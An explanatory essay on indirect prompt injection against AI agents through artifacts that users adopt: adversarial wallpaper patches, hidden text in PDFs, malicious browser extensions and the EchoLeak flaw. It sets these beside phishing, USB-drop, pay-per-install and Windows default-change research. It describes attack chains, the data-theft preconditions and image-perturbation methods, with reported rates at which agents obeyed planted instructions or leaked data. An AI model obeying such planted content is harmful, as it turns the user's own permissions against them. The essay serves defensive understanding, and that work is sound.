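# How people carry attacks to their own AI agents: wallpapers, fonts, shared documents, templates and plugins

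## How something a person adopts can reach an AI agent

AI agents are language models that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as clicking, running commands or sending messages. To do this, an agent reads its user's screen, files, inbox and browser add-ons. Other people made most of what it reads. An attacker with no direct access to the agent can therefore prepare an item that the user will willingly adopt and the agent will later read. An artifact is any item that an agent may read in this way, such as an image, font, document, template or plugin. The payload is the part of an artifact meant to change what the agent does.

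A desktop wallpaper can carry an attack to an AI agent. For example, someone might download a picture of a favourite singer from a website and set it as their background. Weeks later, they ask a computer-use agent, which operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard, to tidy their inbox. The agent takes a screenshot to see what is on the screen, and the wallpaper in that screenshot causes it to open a website the user never asked for. Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) built images of this kind in the laboratory for *MIP against Agent*. Scientific American used a similar story to explain their work in *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, and added that nobody had yet reported such an attack outside an experiment.

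### The chain from attacker to action

The attack has five steps: an attacker prepares an artifact, a person adopts it, the artifact stays in place, the agent reads it, and the agent acts with the person's permissions. The attack fails if any step fails.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* sets out the usual research assumption that the attacker can write to outside resources the agent will later retrieve, for example by posting a review or sending an email, but cannot tamper with the agent, its developer's instructions or the user's request. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) adds attackers who build a component that the agent uses, such as a tool or a code repository. In both cases, the payload has to work on a machine the attacker has never seen, during a task the attacker did not choose. The researchers who altered images told Scientific American that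 they also needed access to the language model inside the agent to design their attack.

Then a person has to adopt the artifact, so it must look worth having, or at least harmless. Whoever adopts it becomes a carrier, someone who unknowingly brings the artifact into the agent's surroundings. Research on phishing and malware explains a good deal about why people do this. The attack fails at this step if the person doesn't download the artifact, or if a mail filter or an app store removes it first.

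A wallpaper stays in place all day, so it can carry an attack until an agent comes by, whereas a web page closes and an email sinks down the inbox. But people change their wallpaper, delete files and install updates, and any of these can remove the payload before an agent sees it. If the agent has long-term memory, the influence can outlast the item that carried it. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*, tested OpenClaw, a personal agent with such a memory, and treated harm that occurred after the attacker had stopped supplying input as a separate category. Attackers who could write into the conversation altered a chosen entry in long-term memory in 60% to 72% of cases without a defence, and in 17% to 20% with the strongest defence tried. The models behind the agent were small or already old by 2026, so the figures are a poor guide to current products, although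 the attack route does not depend on those models.

Next the agent has to read the artifact. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's documentation for developers, describes the loop that makes this likely. The model requests an action such as a click or a screenshot, the developer's software performs it and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action, until the task is done. Each screenshot shows the model whatever is visible on the screen. The model doesn't see a wallpaper hidden behind a maximised window, or any wallpaper if the agent works only inside web pages. Anthropic also runs classifiers on the tool's results, and when they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. In the same documentation, Anthropic still tells developers to keep sensitive data away from the agent.

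Finally, the agent has to act on the payload and be able to do what the attacker wants. It works with the user's logged-in accounts and files, so its requests look normal to a website or mail server. In security engineering terms, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker needs a source (a way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. For the rest, a separate check looks for information from the conversation being sent to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm the transfer or blocks it. OpenAI gives no failure rate for either safeguard. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation advised developers to restrict the agent to a list of approved sites and to have a human confirm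 any step with serious consequences.

In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) divide attacks on language-model applications into seven stages: initial access, privilege escalation, reconnaissance, persistence, command and control, lateral movement and actions on objective. They reviewed thirty-six studies and incidents and found that attacks had grown from three of these stages to five in about three years. Their scheme details what happens once a payload is inside the agent's context, but groups everything before that under "initial access". The five steps above divide up that earlier part because it is where the person is involved.

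### Why a model can take data for instructions

These attacks depend on indirect prompt injection. An attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads, such as a picture, and the agent treats them as if its user had given them.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, imagines a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each candidate's CV. One candidate adds a line telling the model to approve the CV, hidden so that the recruiter doesn't see it but the model still reads it.

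Databases once had a similar weakness. An attacker could type a command into a form field, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending commands and data separately, so that the database can never run data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's rules, the user's request and the retrieved document as one sequence of tokens (small chunks of text) and predicts what comes next.

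Developers mark which parts of a model's input came from the user and which from a tool, and companies train models to respect these labels. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested how much the labels affect the way models represent text internally. They put identical passages under different labels and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. Because only the label varied, the classifiers could not rely on differences in the text. The researchers then applied the classifiers to text whose style contradicted its label. The classifiers identified text that sounded like a user as user text, even when it was labelled as tool output. This confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker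 wanted) rose from 2% where the measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Planted text can mislead an agent without being phrased as an instruction. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes attacks in which the agent mistakes outside content for trusted data and so does the wrong thing while following its real user's request.

Experts disagree about how much better models can get at resisting planted commands. Models now ignore many that would have worked a few years ago, but Ye and colleagues argue that they mostly recognise known attack patterns and have not learned to tell where text comes from, which would leave them exposed to new phrasings. David C doubts that anyone will ever fix the problem the way programmers fixed SQL injection in databases. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that can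 be tricked into using its powers by someone who has fewer. On that view, the sensible course is to limit the model's powers. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist manipulation better than a human employee would, but still recommends designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, when the usual attacker was the person typing. In early 2023, *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that somebody else could supply the malicious text, which made the user the victim. The paper demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. Brodt and colleagues point out that one poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it.

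Criminals now use indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security firm Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Three months later, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) described emails, found by the firm Barracuda, that targeted both the human reader and the reader's AI assistant. These reports show that people are attempting such attacks, but not how often agents comply.

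### How much the person has to do

Greshake and colleagues listed several ways an attacker could deliver a payload, including leaving it where a search would find it, sending it by email, and tricking users into pasting it in themselves. For an agent's user, it is more useful to sort delivery methods into three levels by how much the user has to do.

Some attacks require nothing from the user beyond ordinary use of the agent. Security people call these zero-click attacks, and the standard case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads a company's mail and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An outsider sent an employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot a work question, Copilot retrieved that email along with other material, and its answer sent internal data to the attacker. The term "zero-click" is slightly generous,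 because the employee clicked nothing but did have to use Copilot. Aim Security discovered the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before it became public in June. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5, and Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

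In the wallpaper case, the person only adopts the artifact, and that decision may have no visible connection with the agent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported research by Manifold Security on Claude for Chrome, an assistant that works inside the browser. Any other extension the user had installed could set off some of the assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's mail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the problem high severity, and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking. The extension misused the assistant's controls and did not need to plant any text, so this is not prompt injection in the strict sense. It is still a clear case of adoption, because installing the extension gives a stranger a way to reach the user's inbox.

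The person is most involved when they explicitly ask the agent to handle the artifact. Even then, they may know little about what they are handing over. In a harmless trial described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026), Howard's team gave Claude and Codex, two current assistants, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for worked answers. The page showed five questions and an optional challenge. The file also contained a further problem that no reader of the page could see, and both assistants solved it, even though they had noticed something odd about the document. The trial covered two assistants and one quiz, so it is only an illustration.

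Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, tested a closely related risk. They wrote 300 computer tasks in which the request was innocent and the harm lay in the surroundings or the outcome, such as a form on a fake login page. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did the harmful thing in 73.0% of tasks, and most of the other systems did so in over 90%. When the researchers reworded the requests to make the bad intent plain, the rates fell substantially. The figures call for some caution because a task counted as a successful attack if any one of three runs went wrong, some tasks involved no attacker, only a careless step like forwarding a document with passwords in it, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet dates from 2025. Still, the drop after rewording suggests that agents were judging the request more than the situation.

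The degrees of user involvement differ in who could have stopped the attack. An employee hit by EchoLeak could not have prevented it by acting differently, so only the vendor could have stopped it. The owner of the wallpaper chose it weeks before the attack, too early to connect the two. A user who hands over a file has the best chance to inspect it first, but may see nothing wrong because the payload is invisible. The same email can also involve the user to different degrees. An assistant that searches the whole inbox can read it before the recipient has opened it, but a recipient who asks for a summary has explicitly asked the assistant to read it.

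### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Whether a tricked agent does serious damage depends on what else it can reach. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", names three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside. An attacker can instruct an agent that has all three to fetch a secret and send it to them.

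The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. An agent that sees no private data has nothing worth taking. One that reads only what its user wrote never sees the attacker's instructions, and one with no outward channel may find the secret but cannot deliver it. The lack of an outward channel is the hardest to confirm, because so many ordinary functions can carry information out, such as loading an image from a website or giving the user a link to click. Willison (2025) observed in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that EchoLeak had all three. The wallpaper user's agent does too, since it has access to an inbox, a picture from an unknown website and a browser.

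Nobody designed that last combination. Willison notes that vendors usually fix their own products by closing the outward channel, but they can do nothing about a set of tools that a user has put together from different sources. Anything new the user adopts can supply the missing piece. An agent that was safe because it read only its owner's files may no longer be safe once the owner installs something that fetches web pages.

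The test covers exfiltration, the sending of private data to an attacker. Other harms have fewer preconditions. An agent can delete files or make a payment on a stranger's instructions without revealing any private data, and Zscaler found sites designed to cause this kind of harm. Users can reduce both risks. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* advises them to keep the agent logged out of accounts the task does not require, to read confirmation requests before approving them, and to make specific requests, because a broad instruction to deal with the inbox makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the model.

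David C relays a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. This is workable for an assistant that opens one email at a time. It is harder to apply to screenshots, because one image can contain the user's own files, a colleague's message and a stranger's wallpaper, and the rule would leave the agent with only the stranger's privileges.

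## What phishing and malware research says about people as carriers

Attackers relied on people to carry attacks long before AI agents existed. A phishing email, a USB drive left in a car park and a free program with unwanted extras all depend on someone clicking, plugging in or installing. Researchers have measured how often people do this and asked them why. Their results matter for AI agents because agent experiments rarely test whether people would adopt the harmful artifact. The experimenters usually put it in place themselves.

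In the first half of 2011, according to Microsoft (2011), fewer than 1% of exploits targeted flaws the software's maker had not yet patched. Malware mostly spread by familiar means, including tricking users. 404 Tech Support, summarising the same Microsoft report, attributed 45% of malware propagation to user interaction. AutoRun, a Windows feature that started programs automatically from an inserted disc or drive, accounted for more than a third. Krishnan (2020), in *Exploitation of Human Trust, Curiosity and Ignorance by Malware*, describes a move from "push" to "pull" distribution. Once firewalls made it hard to attack machines directly, attackers waited for victims to fetch the malware themselves. Someone who offers a harmful wallpaper for download uses the same method.

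### What convinces people

*Why Phishing Works* (Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, 2006) studied an early and much simpler version of the problem. The researchers showed 22 university staff and students 19 websites in random order, seven real and twelve fake, and asked which were which. The participants knew that some sites were fake, and their only task was to identify them, but they were still wrong 40% of the time on average.

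The most successful fake was a copy of a bank's homepage, at an address with two v's in place of a w. Twenty of the 22 participants thought it was real, and 17 of the 22 mentioned the page's content as a reason. Some liked an animated bear on the page so much that they reloaded it to watch again. Anyone can copy a web page in moments, but one explanation for trusting this one was that such a video would take a lot of effort to copy. One of the people fooled was a customer of the bank who had expert security knowledge and had used every security indicator in the browser.

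Seventeen participants also judged a real brokerage page to be fake. The page had no graphics, because the company had designed it for phones, and its address belonged to another company.

The five participants who looked only at a page's content got the five lowest scores. One man scored 18 out of 19. He typed each web address by hand into a second window and compared the two pages, and sometimes he also searched for the organisation. He was checking provenance, the record of where an artifact came from and who could have changed it, by a route the attacker did not control. Few people will do this for a bank login, and even fewer will do it for a picture.

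A twentieth site triggered a browser warning about its security certificate. Fifteen of the 22 participants clicked "OK" without reading it, and only one could explain afterwards what he had agreed to. People may click through approval prompts from AI agents in the same way. Dhamija and colleagues found no significant link between a participant's score and their age, sex, education or hours spent on a computer, though a sample of 22 could easily miss one. Browsers have also changed a lot since 2006. On the other hand, people busy with something else probably do worse than people who have come to a lab to spot fakes.

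People judge an item by who sends it as well as by how it looks. Dhamija and colleagues describe an experiment by Jagatic and others, who used social networks to find out which students knew each other and then sent them phishing emails. When the email seemed to come from a friend, 72% responded, compared with 16% when it came from an unknown address. This weakens the hope that carriers will filter what they pass on, since they are likely to trust a file forwarded by a colleague.

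In April 2015, for *Users Really Do Plug in USB Drives They Find*, Tischer, Durumeric and colleagues tested whether people would open files from an unknown sender. They left 297 USB drives in car parks, corridors, classrooms and other places around the University of Illinois campus. The files were web pages containing an image from the researchers' server, so the server could record when somebody opened one on a computer with an internet connection. No code ran on the finder's machine.

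People opened files on 135 drives, or 45%. Tischer and colleagues put the success rate between 45% and 98%, because 290 of the drives had disappeared from where the team left them. The upper figure assumes that everyone who took a drive also plugged it in, so the lower one is safer to quote. The first finder connected a drive within six minutes, and the median time to connection was 6.9 hours.

The researchers varied the drives' appearance, expecting it to make a difference. Some drives had a label reading "confidential" or "final exam solutions", some were attached to a set of keys, some had a return address and some had no label. People opened files on 50% of the drives with tempting labels and 45% of the unlabelled ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The rate was 29% for drives with a return address, perhaps because the finder had another way to reach the owner, but that difference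 could also be due to chance.

In a survey afterwards, 68% of respondents said they had plugged in the drive to find its owner and 18% said they were curious. But on the drives that held both a CV and holiday photos, nearly half of the finders opened a photo first, which suggests that curiosity played a somewhat larger part than they reported. The stated motives also come from a self-selected group, because fewer than half of the people who opened a file let the researchers use their detailed data. Respondents were more averse to risk than the general population in everything except recreation, and knew about as much about computer security as other people at the university, so unusual recklessness is a poor explanation for the result.

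Most respondents (68%) took no precautions. A few scanned the drive with antivirus software or trusted their operating system to protect them. Five protected their main equipment by using a personal computer they were willing to sacrifice or a university computer. Those who used a university computer understood the danger and shifted it to their employer or college.

### Harm that arrives with something useful

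Bundled software involves less deception than a fake bank page, because the person does get the program they wanted. The developer of a popular free program, or a website that offers it for download, earns a fee each time the installer also adds another company's software. The industry calls this pay-per-install.

Thomas, Elices Crespo and colleagues, in *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, followed four of the largest pay-per-install networks from January 2015 to January 2016. The researchers collected the programs on offer every hour and ran them in an isolated environment to see what they did. An installation cost an advertiser about $1.50 in the United States, about $0.80 in Britain, and between two and ten cents in most of the world outside North America, western Europe and Japan. In a typical week the networks distributed about 160 families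 of software. At least one of the 61 antivirus engines consulted flagged 59% of these families as unwanted, though one flag from 61 engines is a low bar. However, the programs that bought installations for longest included ones that inserted advertisements into web pages and ones that frightened users into paying for repairs. Campus Technology's *New York U and Google Researchers Expose Shady Business of Pay-Per-Install* (2016) describes what a victim would notice, such as a flood of advertisements, or pop-ups warning of malware and selling antivirus software that was often fraudulent too.

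Google's Safe Browsing service, which warns people about dangerous sites and downloads, issued over 60 million warnings a week about bundled software, roughly three times as many as for malware. These warnings measure exposure, not installations. To study installations, Thomas and colleagues used a Google tool that removes unwanted programs from users' computers. Of the 15 families it found most often, 14 were paying for installations during the same period, although some copies may have arrived by other means.

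Pay-per-install networks asked for permission, but in one prompt a single "accept" button covered eight programs, and the person had little chance of knowing what any of them did. Some advertisers had their software stay inactive for up to 20 days after installation, by which time few users would connect the trouble with the free program. Freeware, video and pirated-software sites made up a little over half of the sites leading to these bundles, and a free wallpaper site would fit among them.

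Browser extensions can also change after a person has accepted them. Browsers normally update extensions automatically, so anyone who buys a popular extension or takes over its developer's account can send new code to everybody who has installed it. Users aren't asked to approve the new version unless it needs extra permissions. Thomas and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that deceptive extensions affected over 50 million users after escaping detection in Chrome's official store. The estimate does not separate extensions that were harmful from the start, which a careful check at installation could have caught, from those that became harmful after a sale or an update.

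More recently, criminals have built malware into software that works. In September 2025, Trend Micro described one such campaign in *EvilAI Operators Use AI-Generated Code and Fake Apps for Far-Reaching Attacks*. The programs included a recipe manager, a PDF editor and a tool for finding product manuals. Each roughly performed its stated function while stealing data from the user's browser in the background. The operators promoted them through advertisements, search results and links on social media, and some circulated for months before anyone identified them as a threat.

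They also carried valid digital signatures, many of them in the names of companies registered only a year or so earlier. A signature lets a computer check who signed a program and whether anyone has altered it since, but not whether the signer meant harm. The security firm counted cases over about a week on systems it monitors, so its figures don't show the total number of victims. The report is more useful for understanding how people come to install such programs. The usual advice about spotting a fake doesn't help when a recipe manager works as advertised, because its owner has no reason to suspect it.

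In a ClickFix attack, a web page shows an error message or a test to prove that the visitor is human, and presents a command for the visitor to copy and run as the solution. The browser has no suspicious program to block, because the person starts the command by hand. Someone who would never open an attachment from a stranger may well follow what looks like technical help. In some versions the instructions are hosted on an AI service, at an address the reader already knows and trusts.

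### Why training has done little

Organisations usually respond to all this by telling their staff to be careful. The best test of that advice is *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025). UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, randomly divided 19,789 employees into five groups and sent them simulated phishing emails over eight months of 2023. People in the control group who clicked on the link in an email saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw a training page, which was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and gave either general advice or advice about the email they had just fallen for.

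On average, people in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than people in the control group. The study was large enough to make this a real effect, but it is a very small one, and the choice of email mattered far more. Ho and colleagues report the share of recipients who clicked on each:

| Subject of the email | Control group | Range across the four training groups |
|---|---|---|
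| Password reset | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Shared medical document | 9.9% | 8.5–9.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Training cut clicks on the phishing email about a fake account problem by well over half, but very few people clicked on that email even without training. It had almost no effect on clicks on the email about vacation policy. An attacker gains more clicks by choosing a better subject than the hospital prevented with eight months of training.

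Persistence helps the attacker too. In the first month 9.7% of employees clicked, and by the eighth 56% had clicked at least once. Hundreds of people avoided seven emails in a row and then fell for the last. Looking for a gullible minority to train therefore makes little sense, because most employees will click over a long enough period.

Part of the explanation is that people hardly looked at the training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click on a later email than those who began one and gave up, but this may reflect the kind of employee who finishes rather than the exercise itself. Each additional plain page that a person completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. This may also be a selection effect, since only people who keep clicking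 can complete several sessions. How recently employees had taken the annual security course had no significant relationship with whether they clicked.

Ho and colleagues compare their result with earlier trials. Lain and others followed 14,000 employees of a company for 15 months and found no benefit from this kind of training, and some sign of harm. In a later study, the same group found that an email warning of consequences worked as well as the training itself, so the useful part may be the reminder. Laboratory studies had been much more positive, but volunteers may spend fifteen minutes on material that a nurse on a ward closes at once. In *Beyond the Click*, Dawkins and Haney call the value of phishing simulations "hotly-debated" and bring together experts to discuss why so many programmes fail to change behaviour.

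The hospital trial counted clicks in one organisation and tested the kind of training companies commonly buy, so a better course might do more. But employees can at least see a phishing email's sender, wording and link. If training helps this little with something people can inspect, a course on spotting payloads hidden in pictures is unlikely to help much.

### What happened when Microsoft changed the defaults

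Microsoft had more success by changing what a computer did after its owner had made the mistake, and AutoRun was the first large case. Microsoft's *AutoRun changes in Windows 7* (2009) explains that AutoRun was meant to start a program when the user inserted a CD or other media, and that Conficker and other malware were using it to spread. A person who plugged in an infected drive could infect the computer without opening anything.

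Microsoft's restriction of AutoRun took nearly two years to reach most people. Shostack (2011) describes the rollout from inside the company in *Deeper insight into the Security Advisory 967940 update*. Microsoft announced the restriction in April 2009 and offered it to people with older versions of Windows that November, but they had to find the update themselves. Microsoft did not begin sending it through Windows Update until February 2011. The update did not affect CDs and DVDs, and Microsoft gave customers a way to restore the old behaviour. Shostack did not want to call AutoRun a vulnerability, because it was working as designed.

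By May 2011, infections per scanned computer were 59% lower on Windows XP and 74% lower on Windows Vista than in 2010, according to Microsoft's *Autorun-Related Malware Declines and the June 2011 Security Bulletin Release* (2011). The Register's *Malware abusing Windows Autorun plummets* (2011) reports that Microsoft saw about 1.8 million infections by AutoRun-abusing malware at the peak in June 2010 and a little more than 400,000 in May 2011. Computerworld's *Windows XP, Vista AutoRun update reduces malware infections by 82%* (2011) reports a larger decline because it measures from the start of 2011.

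These are before-and-after figures with no control group. Shostack also warned that much of this malware spread in several ways, so Microsoft could not tell which infections AutoRun had caused. Still, the timing of the drop is hard to explain without the update. The Register reports 1.3 million fewer infections in the three months after the update than in the three months before it. Attempted infections also fell, though less steeply, presumably because fewer infected machines remained to spread the malware.

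This worked without anyone having to learn anything. When Tischer's team scattered their drives four years later, people still plugged them in, but Windows no longer automatically ran what was on them. That removed the easiest method of attack, though Tischer and colleagues point out that an attacker can still do damage with a drive in other ways, such as by altering the device itself.

Microsoft's Jerry Bryant told The Register that the company had waited because it needed time to move the rest of the industry to newer technology. Some manufacturers had built products that depended on AutoRun for legitimate purposes.

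An Office macro is a small program inside a document. For years, criminals emailed documents with harmful macros and persuaded recipients to switch them on. Windows can attach a label called the Mark of the Web to files from the internet, as Cybersecurity Dive explains. In 2022, Microsoft began using this existing label to block VBA macros, a common type, by default. Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the banner that users now see, which gives the untrusted source as the reason and links to an article about the risk.

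Proofpoint's *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* reports that attackers' use of macro attachments fell by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. According to Computer Weekly, Proofpoint counted just under 70 campaigns using VBA macros in the first month and just over 21 in the last. The decline continued in 2023, when IBM found 93% less spam with VBA documents than in 2022, and almost none after late March.

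Attackers began looking for alternatives to macros before the block had reached every computer, and the announcement alone seems to have prompted many of them. Microsoft was still rolling out the block in June 2022 and briefly withdrew it in July. According to The Record's *Hacker use of Microsoft macros plummeted after default block*, Microsoft withdrew it because some customers complained, and restored it soon after security experts objected.

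Over the same months, Proofpoint saw campaigns using Windows shortcuts and container files, which hold other files, rise by nearly 175%. Containers appealed to attackers because Windows could put its download label, the Mark of the Web, on the container but not on the document inside. A Microsoft update that November closed part of this gap, and CyberScoop reports that prominent criminal groups then used one popular container format much less. By early 2023, according to Cybersecurity Dive, researchers were seeing a surge in harmful files for OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program. Proofpoint's *Crime Finds a Way* calls the change a "monumental shift" from predictable methods to ones that attackers kept replacing.

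Sellers of bundled software had behaved in much the same way. When Google's Safe Browsing began to check programs for unwanted software, Thomas and colleagues saw the sellers' networks switch to compressed files, then to rarer compressed formats as the checks expanded, and finally to password-protected files. The networks gave victims instructions for opening these files.

The macro figures count campaigns and emails, not infections, so they do not show whether fewer people were harmed after attackers moved to other kinds of file. The AutoRun figures are better evidence on that point. The two cases probably differ because attackers could replace macros more easily than AutoRun. An email can carry dozens of kinds of file, but Windows had no other feature that ran a stranger's program as soon as someone plugged in a drive.

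### How far the comparison with agents goes

Most of what these studies found about people should also hold when people carry attacks to AI agents. People choose a wallpaper or document template by how it looks and whether it works, and a harmful one can look good and work properly. Like the working recipe manager, it gives its owner no reason to complain, and the owner may send it to friends before any agent has read it.

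An agent that automatically reads whatever it comes across resembles a Windows computer with AutoRun, which automatically ran whatever was on a drive. In both cases the product is working as its makers intended, which is why they are slow to restrict it. The experience with Windows suggests that a safer default set by the vendor will protect more people than advice to users, and that an optional setting will protect relatively few, because users have to find it themselves.

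But malware needs to run code, while an attack on an agent may only need the agent to read text. Both of Microsoft's defences depend on this difference. Windows or Office can block a program in a document or on a drive just before it starts and still let the person have the file. With macros switched off, someone can read a whole suspicious report without running them. An agent has no equivalent safe mode, because reading the report is enough to expose it to any instructions in the text.

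Labelling downloads is less effective for a similar reason. Office follows a fixed rule and does not run macros in files that carry the Mark of the Web. A language model can also be given a label, but experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that the style of a passage can outweigh it. The label may also be lost in a screenshot. Windows may have marked a wallpaper as a download, but a screenshot is a new image made on the user's own computer, and nothing in it distinguishes the downloaded pixels from the rest.

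Attackers would also find it easier to switch file types. Criminals who gave up macros needed another kind of file that could start a program, and each time, defenders had something specific to look for. Planted instructions can go into any format that an agent reads, including plain text files, which antivirus programs aren't designed to block. An installable skill, a package of written instructions that gives an agent a new ability, can be harmful without containing any code.

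In other respects, planted text is less useful to an attacker than malware. Malware does the same thing every time it runs on a suitable machine, while planted text works only on some models and some tasks, and a new version of the model can stop it working. Planted text also needs an agent to act on it, whereas malware can act on its own once it has started. The share of USB drives on which people opened a file, 45%, is therefore not a valid estimate of how often an attack on an agent would succeed.

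## Wallpapers and other images on the screen

An attacker can target an agent by putting readable instructions in a picture, such as a fake notice. This works on many models, but the user may notice the text. The attacker can also change the picture's colours so slightly that a person sees nothing odd, while the model inside the agent responds with actions the attacker chose. So far, this has worked reliably only when the researchers had a copy of the model or of a closely related one.

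### How an agent reads the screen

According to Aichberger and colleagues, many agents run a program called a screen parser on the screenshot before choosing their next action. The parser finds the buttons, icons and pieces of text, draws a numbered box around each one and lists what the boxes contain. In their experiments, it found 18 such elements on a desktop and 62 on a social media page. Some agents skip this step and work directly from the screenshot.

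The agent's software then resizes the screenshot and passes it to a vision-language model, a language model that accepts images as well as text. The model also receives the user's request, the developer's instructions, notes on earlier steps and the parser's list. It replies in text, usually with some reasoning, a plan and an action in a fixed format, such as a click on one of the numbered boxes. Other software extracts the action and carries it out. The agent in these experiments could also run any Python code the model wrote, so a single reply could contain a series of actions.

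The parser may leave the wallpaper out of its list, but the model still receives it as part of the screenshot.

### What an altered image is

A computer stores a picture as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A vision-language model uses these numbers to compute its reply. Someone with a copy of the model can work out which small changes to the numbers make a particular reply more likely, and keep adjusting the picture until the model gives that reply almost every time. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial image.

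A person doesn't see the difference because each pixel value changes very little, leaving at most a faint grain. But in the model's calculation, a huge number of these small changes all push towards the same reply, and their effects add up. The picture contains no words, so a filter that searches for suspicious text finds nothing. Seip and Hein (2026), in *Preference Redirection via Attention Concentration*, say that people either miss their changes entirely or mistake the result for a low-quality image. Aichberger and colleagues took their limit on visible change from earlier research on such images.

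### The wallpaper experiments

Aichberger and colleagues presented their work in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They ran their tests in Windows Agent Arena, a simulated Windows computer from Microsoft with 154 everyday tasks for agents. The agent used Llama 3.2 Vision, a family of models that Meta lets anyone download. The team altered a patch covering about a seventh of the screen, either in the middle of a wallpaper or in a picture posted on the social network Bluesky. Some patches were meant to make the agent open a pornographic website, and others to make it fill the computer's memory. The team counted a trial as a success only if the model's reply exactly matched the planned series of actions.

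The team began with patches that were each made for one request on one screen. These worked every time for that request and screen, and often for other requests on the same screen. They never worked on a different screen, even when only the desktop icons had moved.

The team made the next patches using 12 requests and 12 screens, then tested them on 12 other requests and 12 other screens. The patches worked on the new desktops in every trial at temperature 0 and in about 90% at temperature 1. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses each token. At 0 it always picks the most likely one, while at 1 it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated.

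The table gives success rates for both kinds of patch. A range covers the two harmful actions.

| Patch and test | Wallpaper, temperature 0 | Wallpaper, temperature 1 | Social media post, temperature 0 | Social media post, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for one screen: same screen, new requests | 78–91% | 33–66% | 57–100% | 31–46% |
| Made for one screen: new screens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
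| Made for many screens: new screens and requests | 100% | 89–90% | 100% | 75–84% |
| Made for many screens: new screens, requests and parser | 40–59% | 24–36% | 62–98% | 29–71% |

A different parser produces different boxes and a different list, which cut the wallpaper's success rate by about half or more. The patch still worked in a substantial share of trials on an agent with a parser it was not designed for.

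In most of these tests, the agent encountered the patch at the start of its task. The team also asked an agent to summarise the latest posts on Bluesky, which required it to open a browser and find the site first. When it reached the site and encountered the patch on a new screen, the attack worked in 42% to 67% of trials at temperature 0. At temperature 1, the agent failed to reach the site in four out of five runs. A reliable agent is therefore likely to run at lower temperatures, where the attack also works best.

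### Where the attack fails

The attacker needs the model's internals to make the patch. Anyone can get these for Llama 3.2, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish theirs. Aichberger and colleagues made one wallpaper patch for three versions of Llama 3.2, and it worked on all three in more than nine out of ten trials. It failed in every trial on a fourth version, which was the same size as one of the three and differed from it only in its later training.

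Other teams have had more success transferring attack images between related models. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, altered single pictures on web pages, such as product photos, so that the agent would click on the attacker's item. Pictures made for one open model worked on close relatives of that model in 81% to 94% of trials, but on models from other families in only 4.5% to 24%. Han's pictures probably transferred better than Aichberger's because they only had to influence a choice between a few items on a page, while Aichberger's had to make the model produce several lines of commands without a mistake.

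The patch must also be uncovered. In the desktop tests, the icons moved around but never overlapped the patch, and in the social media tests, the altered post was always at the top of the feed. In ordinary use, most people have windows open when they ask an agent for help, and these could cover a patch in the wallpaper.

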